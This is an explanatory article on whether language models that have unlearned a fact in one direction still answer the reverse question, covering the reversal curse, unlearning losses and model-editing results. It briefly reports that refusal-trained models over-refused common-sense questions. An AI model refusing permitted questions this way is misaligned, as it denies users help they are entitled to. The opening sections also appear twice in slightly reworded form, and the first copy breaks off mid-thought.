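# Reverse Questions After One-Directional Unlearning in Language Models

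## Forward questions, reverse questions and how a fact is unlearned

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) come to hold many facts. Sometimes people want some of this information removed. A private person may ask for deletion under a right-to-be-forgotten law, or an author may object to a model that recites a copyrighted book. Training a new model from scratch without the text in question would remove it, but this is usually too expensive. Machine unlearning covers the cheaper methods, which adjust the trained model until it stops giving particular answers.

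Many of these methods use questions, and each question gives one part of a fact and asks for another. For example, the fact that Prince William is a son of Prince Charles, now King Charles III, can answer either "Who is a son of Prince Charles?" or "Who is the father of Prince William?" A model trained to stop answering the first question may still answer the second by naming Charles. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether it counts as a failure.

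### One fact, two probabilities

Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple (h, r, t), for head entity, relation and tail entity. Here the triple is (Prince Charles, son, Prince William). The forward question gives the head and asks for the tail, and the reverse question gives the tail and asks for the head. In unlearning, the developer trains away the answer to the forward question. Some authors call the reverse question an inverse query, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) uses "source" and "target" instead of head and tail.

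A proper reverse question uses the inverse relation, and swapping the two names does not always give that relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states that if training presents a fact A R B, the fair test is whether the model can produce A from B under the inverse relation R⁻¹, and that some sentences have no such inverse. For example, "The soup is hot" does not support any question whose only right answer is "the soup." Family relations do have inverses, but the number of right answers can change with the direction. William has one father, but Charles has two sons, so a model that answers "Prince Harry" when asked the forward question about Charles's son is correct but has not produced B, which here is William.

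Why should the two questions come apart at all? In a family-tree database they would not, because one entry serves both. The usual kind of language model, though, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and the probability it gives to a whole answer *a* after a question *q* is a product of such predictions:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

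The forward question therefore calls for P("Prince William" | "Who is a son of Prince Charles?") and the reverse question for P("Prince Charles" | "Who is the father of Prince William?"). Because these probabilities concern different strings of text, no rule of probability relates them. A model could assign 0.9 to one and nearly zero to the other without any formal inconsistency. Whether training links them in practice has to be measured.

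### The reversal curse

The best-known measurement concerns learning, not unlearning. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models (trained existing models a little further) on short statements about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a fictional film. Thirty facts appeared only with the name first and thirty only with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint that such facts can be stated in either order. Each fact had thirty paraphrases per order. The researchers then asked questions in both directions, using wordings that were not in the training data.

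The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name 96.7% of the time when both the training text and the question put the description first. When both put the name first, it gave the exact description 50.0% of the time. This score is lower partly because a whole description is harder to match word for word than a name. When the question reversed the trained order, the scores were 0.1% for facts trained description first and 0.0% for facts trained name first.

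More telling than the zeros, I'd argue, is a second check.

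## Forward questions, reverse questions and how a fact is unlearned

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) come to store many facts. Sometimes people want one of those facts removed. A private person may request deletion under a right-to-be-forgotten law, or an author may object to a model that recites a copyrighted book. Training a new model from scratch without the offending text would solve the problem but is usually too expensive. Machine unlearning methods are cheaper because they adjust the existing model until it stops giving particular answers.

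Many of these methods use questions, and each question gives one part of a fact and asks for another. For example, Prince William is a son of Prince Charles, now King Charles III. One can ask "Who is a son of Prince Charles?" or "Who is the father of Prince William?" A model trained to stop answering the first question may still answer the second by naming Charles. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether it counts as a failure.

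### One fact, two probabilities

Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple (h, r, t), for head entity, relation and tail entity. Here the triple is (Prince Charles, son, Prince William). The forward question gives the head and asks for the tail. In unlearning, the developer trains away the answer to this question. The reverse question gives the tail and asks for the head. Some authors call the reverse question an inverse query, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) uses "source" and "target" for head and tail.

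A proper reverse question uses the inverse relation, which swapping the two names does not always produce. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), if training presents a fact A R B, the fair test is whether the model can produce A from B under the inverse relation R⁻¹. Some sentences have no such inverse. For example, "The soup is hot" does not lead to any question with "the soup" as its one right answer. Family relations do have inverses, but the number of right answers can change with the direction. Charles has two sons and William has one father, so a model asked to name a son of Charles can correctly answer "Prince Harry" without producing William, the tail of this triple.

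In a family-tree database the two questions could not come apart, because one entry serves both. The usual kind of language model, though, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The probability it gives to a whole answer *a* after a question *q* is a product of such predictions:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The relevant probability is P("Prince William" | "Who is a son of Prince Charles?") for the forward question and P("Prince Charles" | "Who is the father of Prince William?") for the reverse question. These probabilities concern different strings of text, and no rule of probability links them, so a model could assign 0.9 to one and nearly zero to the other. Only measurement can show whether training links them in practice.

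### The reversal curse

The best-known measurement concerns learning, not unlearning. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models (trained existing models a little further) on short statements about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. Thirty facts appeared only with the name first, and thirty only with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had thirty paraphrases in each order used. The researchers then asked questions in both directions, using wordings that were not in the training data.

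The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name 96.7% of the time when both training and the question put the description first. When both put the name first, it gave the exact description 50.0% of the time. This score was lower partly because a whole description is harder to match word for word than a name. When the questions reversed the trained order, the two scores were 0.1% and 0.0%.

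A model can score zero even if it has learned a fact weakly, so the researchers also compared the probabilities the models gave to different names. Given the description, the models rated the correct name no more likely than a random name from the same dataset. Using other model sizes, a second model family and a dataset of 40,000 documents did not improve the results. This is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails on questions that give B and ask for A.

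Berglund and colleagues also tested facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded on 33% of those pairs. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, and one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success, so the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and its privacy training may have suppressed some answers. The Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Berglund and colleagues call this part of their evidence tentative, which seems right.

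In another of their results that is important for unlearning, GPT-3 models of every size, given three worked examples, correctly reversed a statement 97 to 100% of the time when it was in the prompt. The models could therefore invert a statement they were given, but failed to recall the reversed fact from their weights. Proposed explanations differ on whether the weights store each direction separately or both directions draw on something shared.

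### How recent models do

The reversal curse still occurs in its strict form. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), fine-tuning on husband–wife and parent–child facts in only one direction left accuracy on the reverse questions at zero. Accuracy rose to nearly 50% when the training data also included seemingly empty statements, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice.

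For facts that a model learned from ordinary text, the most thorough recent measurement comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Its "direct" question asks for the entity that the source passage mentions second, and its reverse question asks for the one mentioned first. The main comparison includes only facts that a model could complete when given the original passage up to the missing name. To count as recalling a fact in a given direction, the model had to be right more often than wrong over eight attempts on each of two phrasings.

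By that standard, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts directly and 74% in reverse. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. The gap is much smaller than 97 against 0, and GPT-5's fell from 9 points to 2 when it reasoned before answering. When the models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model still holds the association but has trouble retrieving it. Two design choices could have affected their figures. They selected facts by whether the model could complete the passage, which favours the direct question because both have the same answer, but they report that the pattern holds without that selection. The reverse questions also often include an added detail to make the answer unique (a film's director as well as the festival where it premiered),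 which may have made some of them easier than a bare reversal.

A model needs a different ability when the fact is already in the prompt and it only has to label the relation. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) gave five small open models a sentence and asked them to choose the relation from one person or thing to another from three options, including the inverse relation. Direction mattered on sentences from the FewRel dataset, where the mean scores were 35.0 from head to tail and 54.1 from tail to head. On TekGen, the scores were 56.4 and 54.6, which did not differ significantly. Small models can evidently confuse "father" and "child" even with the sentence in the prompt. This seems at odds with the near-perfect reversals of 2023, but those tests used one fixed template for each direction and asked for the missing name or description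 instead of a label. A wrong reverse answer after unlearning may therefore come from misreading the relation, so a test needs the same model's score from before the unlearning.

### Training a model to stop answering

An unlearning experiment uses two sets of question-answer pairs. The forget set holds the answers the model should stop giving, and the retain set holds those it should keep giving. In TOFU, a widely used benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. They fine-tuned models on all the pairs, and the task is to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, nothing about them exists elsewhere in the training text, so the researchers can also train a model on the retain set alone. An unlearned model should behave like this retrained model, as though it had never been trained on the forget set.

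Ordinary training lowers a loss, which for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The simplest way to unlearn is to run this backwards. Gradient ascent (GA) raises the loss on the forget set, or, what comes to the same thing, minimises

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where x is the question, y the answer to be forgotten, and π_θ(y | x) the probability that the current model gives it. The question is only a condition here; the loss falls on the tokens of the answer. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, an early application of the method to language models, found this much more effective than including the question's own tokens in the loss.

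Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Reducing an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers L_GA exactly as much as reducing it from certainty to one in a thousand, so the updates stay at full strength long after the answer is gone. Yao and colleagues saw the effects while unlearning harmful replies. After about 200 batches, the loss on those replies had passed 60 and the model still gave them. After about 1,000, it produced blank space or nonsense, even on harmless questions.

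The common remedy is to add a loss term for the retain set. "Gradient difference" lowers the loss on retained examples while raising it on forgotten ones. Other variants penalise drift from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Both help, but neither limits how far the loss on forgotten examples can rise, which is what damages the model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it from a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers, by keeping only the worse ones. Its loss compares the current model with the original, π_ref:

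$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The 1 inside the logarithm is what sets the floor. Its effect shows up in the size of the updates, which equal those of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the two models give the same probabilities and W is 1, so the first step is a gradient-ascent step. With β set to 1, W falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was initially, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely, so the example then has little effect on training. As β approaches zero, W stays at 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. In a simple logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point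 in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to only the logarithm of that number.

In refusal training, the developer instead keeps the questions of the forget set, replaces their answers with some version of "I do not know the answer", and trains the model on these in the ordinary way alongside the retain set. TOFU supplies a hundred such refusals. The old answer, "Prince William", becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely, and a model can learn to refuse without losing much of the knowledge behind the answer. It can also learn to refuse too often. Zhang and colleagues saw models trained this way say they did not know the answers to common-sense questions.

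### Scoring what is left

The usual score for forgetting is ROUGE-L recall. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the true answer share in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the number of words in the true answer. A perfect copy scores 1.

Word overlap is a crude measure of whether an answer is correct. One of the TOFU answers reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that replaces the last two words with "Romance" gets the fact wrong but still scores 0.8, because eight of the ten words match. When the true answer is short, a correct response can score as low as a wrong one. Against "Prince Charles", both "King Charles III" and "Prince Andrew" score 0.5, though the first is right. A forward question may call for a sentence and its reverse for only a name, in which case the same score means different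 things in the two directions.

The target score after unlearning is above zero, because a model that doesn't know an answer can still match some of its phrasing. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on samples of the TOFU data before it had seen any of the invented authors and 0.98 after fine-tuning. A score near zero can mean that the model now produces gibberish, so *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes the retrained model's score as the goal.

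Maini and colleagues add a statistical test of "forget quality", which compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models favour true answers over false ones. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison to pass this test while largely preserving the model's other abilities. ROUGE-L on the forget and retain sets is still standard, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports it beside TOFU's aggregate measures.

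These tests mostly revisit the questions the developer trained on. Maini and colleagues themselves warned that an algorithm might change a model's output only near a particular query, making the fact seem unlearned when it isn't. A paraphrase is only a mild test of this, because it has the same answer as the original question, whereas the answer to a reverse question is the other entity.

### Learned in one order, or learned in both

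A reverse answer that survives unlearning has a different starting point from the reversal curse. The curse concerns facts that appeared in only one order during training, so the model never learned the reverse answer. A well-known fact has usually appeared in both orders. Text about the royal family, for example, often gives Charles as William's father and William as Charles's son, so a model trained on it can answer both questions before any unlearning begins. In controlled experiments reported in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training the same kind of model on both orders made its forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

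Unlearning then trains against one direction. If the forget set contains "Who is a son of Prince Charles?", the forgetting terms of gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training all act on the probabilities of answers to that question. The probability of "Prince Charles" given "Who is the father of Prince William?" appears in none of them. It can change only through weights that serve both questions, or through general damage to the model. (Should the retain set happen to include the reverse question, the retain term will hold its answer in place.)

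TOFU tests unlearning on facts about invented authors. Maini and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to put the author's full name in each question, so fine-tuning presents most of these facts with the name first and the attribute after. Because of the reversal curse, a model trained this way would probably fail many reverse questions even before unlearning, so a low reverse score afterward would not be evidence of forgetting. A fair test needs facts that the model could recall in both directions before unlearning.

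## The view that each direction is stored separately

A model that can name both a son of Prince Charles and the father of Prince William may have stored the two answers separately, learning one from text that mentions Charles first and the other from text that mentions William first. If so, unlearning "Who is a son of Prince Charles?" would weaken only the first answer, and the model should still name Charles as William's father.

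### What the training objective leaves open

Take the training sentence "Prince Charles has a son, Prince William." Next-token training lowers the loss on each token in turn. Ignoring the connecting words, the total loss has one part for each name:

$$L = -\log P(h) - \log P(t \mid h, r)$$

The second part falls as "Prince William" becomes more likely after the words about Charles. Neither part contains P(h | t, r⁻¹), the probability of "Prince Charles" after "The father of Prince William is".

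For a probability distribution over pairs of people, this omission would not matter much. One can split the probability of a pair in either order,

$$P(h)\,P(t \mid h) = P(t)\,P(h \mid t)$$

so a change to a factor on the left requires some change on the right. That rule does not bind a language model, whose probabilities are for strings of text. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, draw the consequence for learning. If one entity always comes first in the training text, next-token training makes the second more likely given the first and guarantees nothing about the opposite probability. The same holds for unlearning, which only pushes the forward probability the other way.

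### A hundred people and a hundred birthplaces

A small example shows how far the two directions can separate. Suppose there are 100 people and 100 birthplaces, matched one to one, and a question is equally likely to concern any of the people. For each person, a reasoner gives probability 0.9 to the right birthplace and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 99 places. One of the people, Ana, was born in Lima. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the person born in Lima is Ana (the equal priors cancel):

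$$P(\text{Ana} \mid \text{Lima}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 99 \times \frac{0.1}{99}} = 0.90$$

Now suppose P(Lima | Ana) drops to 0.01, with the lost probability spread evenly over the other places, while the reasoner's beliefs about the other 99 people stay the same. Then

$$P(\text{Ana} \mid \text{Lima}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 99 \times \frac{0.1}{99}} \approx 0.09$$

A coherent reasoner has to make this second change. It could keep the reverse probability at 0.90 only by making an absurdly large change to the prior, raising Ana's share of the people a question might concern from 1% to about 48%.

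Unlearning a fact in one direction need not remove it in the other. After unlearning, a language model could give "Lima" a probability of 0.01 when the question names Ana, but still give "Ana" a probability of 0.90 when the question names Lima.

Carry-over is the rise in forgetting on reverse questions divided by the rise on forward questions, both measured from the original model. If forgetting means the drop in the right answer's probability, carry-over is 0.81/0.89, or about 0.91, for the coherent reasoner and zero for the language model just described.

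In this example, with 100 possible places, a probability of 0.01 means the reasoner has no idea where Ana was born. Yet Ana is still the best single guess for Lima, at 0.09 against about 0.009 for each of the others, because the reasoner is fairly sure where everyone else was born. A test that checked only the top answer would mark the reverse question correct both before and after the update, even though the reasoner had updated correctly. An unchanged probability is therefore much better evidence of separate storage than an unchanged top answer.

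### Changing the objective

If the training objective causes the separation, a different objective should reduce it. Lv and colleagues tested this with GLM, a family of models that supports both next-token prediction and blank infilling. Blank infilling hides a stretch of text and trains the model to restore it from the words on both sides. When the hidden text is a name and a description follows, the model practices predicting the name from the description.

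Lv and colleagues fine-tuned GLM on the invented name-first facts from the original reversal-curse experiments. With next-token prediction, the models with 2 and 10 billion parameters scored 69% and 72% in the trained direction and zero in reverse. With blank infilling on the same facts, they scored 72% and 63% in the trained direction, and 88% and 74% in reverse. (As before, names are easier to match exactly than descriptions.)

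Llama models do not support blank infilling, so the researchers built a substitute called BICO. During fine-tuning, BICO lets each token draw on both earlier and later tokens, hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to restore them. By default, half of the training steps still use next-token prediction, because models trained without it had trouble ending their answers. Reverse accuracy rose from zero to 68% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and to 72% for the 13-billion-parameter one, with no loss in the trained direction.

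These results fit separate storage well, since both methods succeed by training the missing direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* likewise reports that masked training helps only if the model has to predict the source entity. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* uses controlled experiments to rule out that the models did not understand the inverse relation, and attributes the failure to word order.

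Lv and colleagues also found that neither blank infilling nor BICO solved the problem when the training text put the description first and the test asked for the description. BICO made the right description more likely, but exact matches hardly improved. The training objective therefore cannot be the only cause. The researchers suspect that a model treats a name as having many possible descriptions, so no single one stands out.

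The other result comes from translation, where Llama-7B could already translate 51 of 100 English phrases into Chinese. Next-token training on the same phrases from Chinese into English raised this to 63, and BICO raised it to 69. Ordinary training in one direction therefore improved the other by 12 points, which strict separation would not predict. Some of the gain may come from learning the task format, because the test sentences closely resemble the training sentences with the two languages exchanged. Still, the zero scores from experiments on invented names may not hold where a model already has some ability in both directions, as it does with most facts that anyone would want to unlearn.

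### How much one text affects another

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, can also estimate directly how much a training text in one order affects an answer in the other, without retraining the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The method starts from weights that minimise the average loss on N training texts. If one text z gets a little extra weight ε, the best weights shift slightly, and so does any quantity *f* that depends on them, such as the log-probability of an answer. The rate of change is

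$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in weight space that raises the loss on z fastest, and ∇f is the direction that raises *f* fastest. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The influence is large and positive when the weight change that makes z more likely also makes the answer more likely.

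Grosse and colleagues began with the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". They noticed that the most influential training texts consistently mentioned the first presidency before Washington. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote short texts containing invented facts, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewordings that kept the meaning still influenced the matching prompt when the name came last, but their influence fell sharply when the name came first.

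The influence of the flipped sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", did not fall quite to zero. When the researchers deleted the part about the presidency, the influence stayed the same, so it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not the relation. They found the same pattern with an invented substance and its ingredients, and with facts about real things.

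Order also mattered for translation. For an English-to-Mandarin question, putting the Mandarin before the English in the training texts usually cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. In one example from Grosse and colleagues, influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so little of the remaining influence can have come from pairing it with the English.

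Influence is relevant to unlearning because ε can be negative. Adding a second copy of a text corresponds to ε = 1/N, and deleting the text corresponds to ε = −1/N. Let z be a sentence that names Charles before William, and let *f* be the log-probability of "Prince Charles" as the answer to the reverse question. If the influence of z on *f* is close to zero, training without z should leave the reverse answer almost unchanged.

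Gradient ascent has a similar formula. One step with learning rate η moves the weights by η∇L(z), which changes *f* by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \eta\, \nabla f^{\top} \nabla L(z)$$

The same two gradients appear, without the matrix between them. If they are nearly orthogonal, a step that damages the forward answer should barely affect the reverse one. This first-order prediction treats the effect of a weight change as linear, so it is most reliable for small changes. An unlearning run takes many steps, and the effects of curvature can accumulate. Dropping H⁻¹ also changes how much each direction in weight space counts, so a small influence makes a small Δf plausible but does not guarantee it.

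Grosse and colleagues propose a mechanism for the effect of word order. A transformer (the standard design for language models) processes text through a stack of layers. The lower layers build a representation of the words already read, and the top layers work out the details of the next word. In "The first President was George Washington", the lower layers process "The first President" and the top layers produce "George Washington". When the sentence is reversed, the lower layers process the name and the top layers produce the description. The layers do not share weights, so updating the information about Washington in one part of the stack does not directly update it in the other.

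This evidence is limited because the calculation covers only the feed-forward layers (described below) and only small changes around the final weights. Grosse and colleagues say that training may connect the two orders through nonlinear processes that influence functions miss. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

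The straight-line picture also seems incomplete. The gradient-ascent formula treats two examples symmetrically, so training on the first should affect the second as much as the reverse. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) found that influence between examples in language models was generally asymmetrical. The asymmetry did not follow any sensible logic, such as correct transitive inference, so there is little reason to expect models to reliably work out what a new fact implies. It also makes these formulas unreliable for precise forecasts. The word-order result deserves more trust than the method in general because the reversal-curse experiments found the same thing by training models.

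### The subject as key, the attribute as value

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a chosen factual question. Research on this technique offers a more specific account of where the two directions might be stored. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's current representation into a vector *k*. The second, *W*, multiplies *k* to produce the layer's output *v*. One can treat *W* as a lookup table that holds many key-value pairs, with *k* as the key and *v* as the value.

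Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where this lookup happens. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a thousand factual prompts and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in a middle layer, recovered 8.7 points by itself. The feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points at that token and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues conclude that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's attributes at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt.

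Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), rewrites one entry in this table. Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The editor first finds the tower's key, k\*, by averaging the vector *k* at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over a set of texts with random openings. Next comes a search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty in this search discourages changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, the editor changes the matrix:

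$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

*C* describes how keys typically vary, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the tower's entry now holds the new value. For any other key *k*, the output becomes

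$$\hat{W}k = Wk + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction at the end measures how closely *k* resembles the tower's key, k\*, after *C* discounts the features that keys usually share. It equals 1 when *k* is k\* and is close to zero for an unrelated key.

For the reverse question, "Which famous tower is in Rome?", the model processes "Rome" and looks up an entry under Rome's key. The tower's key arises only after the model has processed the words "Eiffel Tower", which are the answer here, so the edited entry is not used until the model has already produced that answer. A small overlap between the two keys would not help, because v\* was chosen to produce the word "Rome". Mixing some of it into Rome's entry would make the model more likely to output "Rome", when the answer should be the tower.

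The same reasoning explains why ROME works well on paraphrases. On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the original questions and 88.1% of the rewordings. A reworded question still contains the subject's name, so it leads to the same key.

Meng and colleagues show that an entry under the tower's key is enough to control the forward answer, but they traced only prompts that name the subject and ask for the attribute. The claim that a second entry under Rome's key controls the reverse answer is an inference from the design of the layer, and it assumes that reverse recall works in the same way.

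### Edited facts in reverse

The behavior of edited models largely fits the formula. After the edit above, when a prompt names the Eiffel Tower, GPT-2 writes about it as though it were in Rome. GPT-2 writes about the Colosseum if the prompt is about Rome but doesn't name the tower.

In *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested this on a large scale with a benchmark called BAKE. They drew facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and edited them to be false. For example, one edit changes the answer to "Paris is the capital of" from France to England. The reverse prompt is then "The capital of England is". The old answer is London, and the answer consistent with the edit is Paris. Ma and colleagues kept only the facts for which the unedited model ranked the old reverse answer above the new one, so every model starts with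 a reverse score of zero.

The benchmark includes 4,694 edits to relations whose inverse has one right answer, such as "capital of". It tests these with both an open question and a yes-or-no question ("Whether the capital of England is Paris?"). Another 3,184 edits are to relations whose inverse has many right answers, such as "written by", so it tests these only with yes-or-no questions.

The scoring is lenient. An open question counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, whether or not it would produce either. The scores for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, as percentages of the edits with a single right reverse answer, are nevertheless very low:

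| Method | What it changes | Forward | Reverse, open | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One layer, by ordinary gradient training | 97.85 | 0.27 | 8.11 |
| ROME | One entry in one feed-forward layer | 99.39 | 0.32 | 41.06 |
| MEMIT | Entries in several feed-forward layers | 99.71 | 0.17 | 29.85 |
| AlphaEdit | Weights, along directions that least disturb other facts | 99.11 | 0.81 | 37.55 |
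| WISE | An added memory module | 99.71 | 3.12 | 43.87 |
| IKE | The prompt only | 96.34 | 45.79 | 76.45 |

A model could score low on an open question even if editing had made "Paris" more likely, because "London" is a strong answer and could still be ahead. Ma and colleagues therefore measured the probabilities. Editing did not make the new reverse answer more likely, and in some cases made it less likely. In an earlier run with ROME on the same model, the probability of the old reverse answer exceeded that of the new one by 34.00 percentage points before editing and by 33.86 points afterwards. This is the kind of evidence needed for the birthplace example, and it shows almost no carry-over to the reverse question.

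KN, a method that modifies individual "knowledge neurons", is an apparent exception, but a rise in a reverse score can reflect damage to the model. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, KN scored 41% on open reverse questions, compared with 3% for ROME. However, it succeeded on only 39% of the forward questions, which makes it a poor editing method. On Llama-2, KN lowered the probability of both reverse answers. This narrowed the gap between them, so the new answer was more often the likelier one.

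Edits also carry over better to other kinds of question than to reverse questions. With ROME on GPT-J, 46% of edits passed a test that combined the edited fact with a further fact about the new answer, and 18% passed a test with longer chains of facts. Only 2.8% passed the open reverse test. The comparison is rough because the first two figures come from other studies with different data. Still, the gap is consistent with the key-value account, in which a chain that uses the edited fact in its original direction can draw on the edited entry, but a reverse question cannot.

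ROME does better on yes-or-no questions, scoring 41%. Ma and colleagues take the gap between the two formats as a sign that edited models can recognise a reversed fact more easily than produce it. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap for facts that models had learned in the ordinary way. A simpler explanation for ROME's score is that "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" contains "Paris", the subject of the edit, so the model can draw on the edited forward memory even though the question is posed in reverse. A general drift towards "yes" would also raise the score. KN's 37% on Llama-2 suggests that some of this happens, since KN failed on more than half of the forward questions.

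Ma and colleagues tried to repair the problem with a method called BIRD. It builds on an old observation about word vectors, that the vector for an object lies near the vector for its subject plus a vector for the relation. While searching for ROME's value v\*, BIRD adds four terms:

$$L_{BIRD} = L_{ROME} + \alpha\,[L_1 + L_2 - \beta\,(L_3 + L_4)]$$

L₁ shrinks as the subject plus the forward relation comes closer to the new object. L₂ shrinks as the new object plus the inverse relation comes closer to the subject. L₃ and L₄ measure the corresponding distances for the old object, and they have a minus sign, so minimizing the loss increases those distances. The weights α and β set the strength of the added terms.

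BIRD helped slightly with yes-or-no questions, raising Llama-2's score from 40.8% with ROME to 42.7%. On open reverse questions, the score rose from 0.26% to 0.28%. The key-value account suggests this is because BIRD searches for a better value but still writes it under the subject's key. In the Paris example, the entry under "England" does not change, so the reverse question does not reach the information BIRD stored about the inverse relation.

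The real exception is IKE, which leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact and some demonstrations in the prompt. It scored 46% on open reverse questions and 76% on yes-or-no ones. Because the edited fact is in the prompt, the model does not have to look it up using either name as a key, and attention can connect the two names in whichever order the question needs. The high scores also show that Llama-2 can work with these inverse relations, so the problem lies in what an edit to the weights makes available to the model.

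### Replacing an answer and erasing one

Editing and unlearning both work on the forward question and reduce the probability of its old answer. Refusal training is particularly similar to editing because it replaces "Prince William" with "I do not know the answer". The method in BAKE most like refusal training is plain fine-tuning, which had almost no effect on open reverse questions and had the lowest yes-or-no score in the table. Ma and colleagues describe gradient updates in general as short-sighted in this respect.

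BAKE's reverse questions, however, are about the new fact. After the edit that makes Paris the capital of England, they test whether the model names Paris as the capital of England. For unlearning, the relevant test would be whether the model still names Paris as the capital of France, which BAKE's reverse prompts do not cover. In informal tests, a GPT-2 model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome still associated the tower with Paris when the prompt started from Paris. The old reverse association outlasted the forward one, as separate storage would lead one to expect, but this evidence comes from only a few prompts.

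Editing and unlearning are also likely to damage the model differently. ROME changes a single matrix and is designed to preserve the model's other associations with the subject. Gradient ascent typically updates weights throughout the network and has no target answer at which to stop. It may therefore impair reverse answers by degrading the model, as KN did. If so, editing results would underestimate how much reverse forgetting a harsh unlearning run produces, but that forgetting would not be evidence of shared storage.

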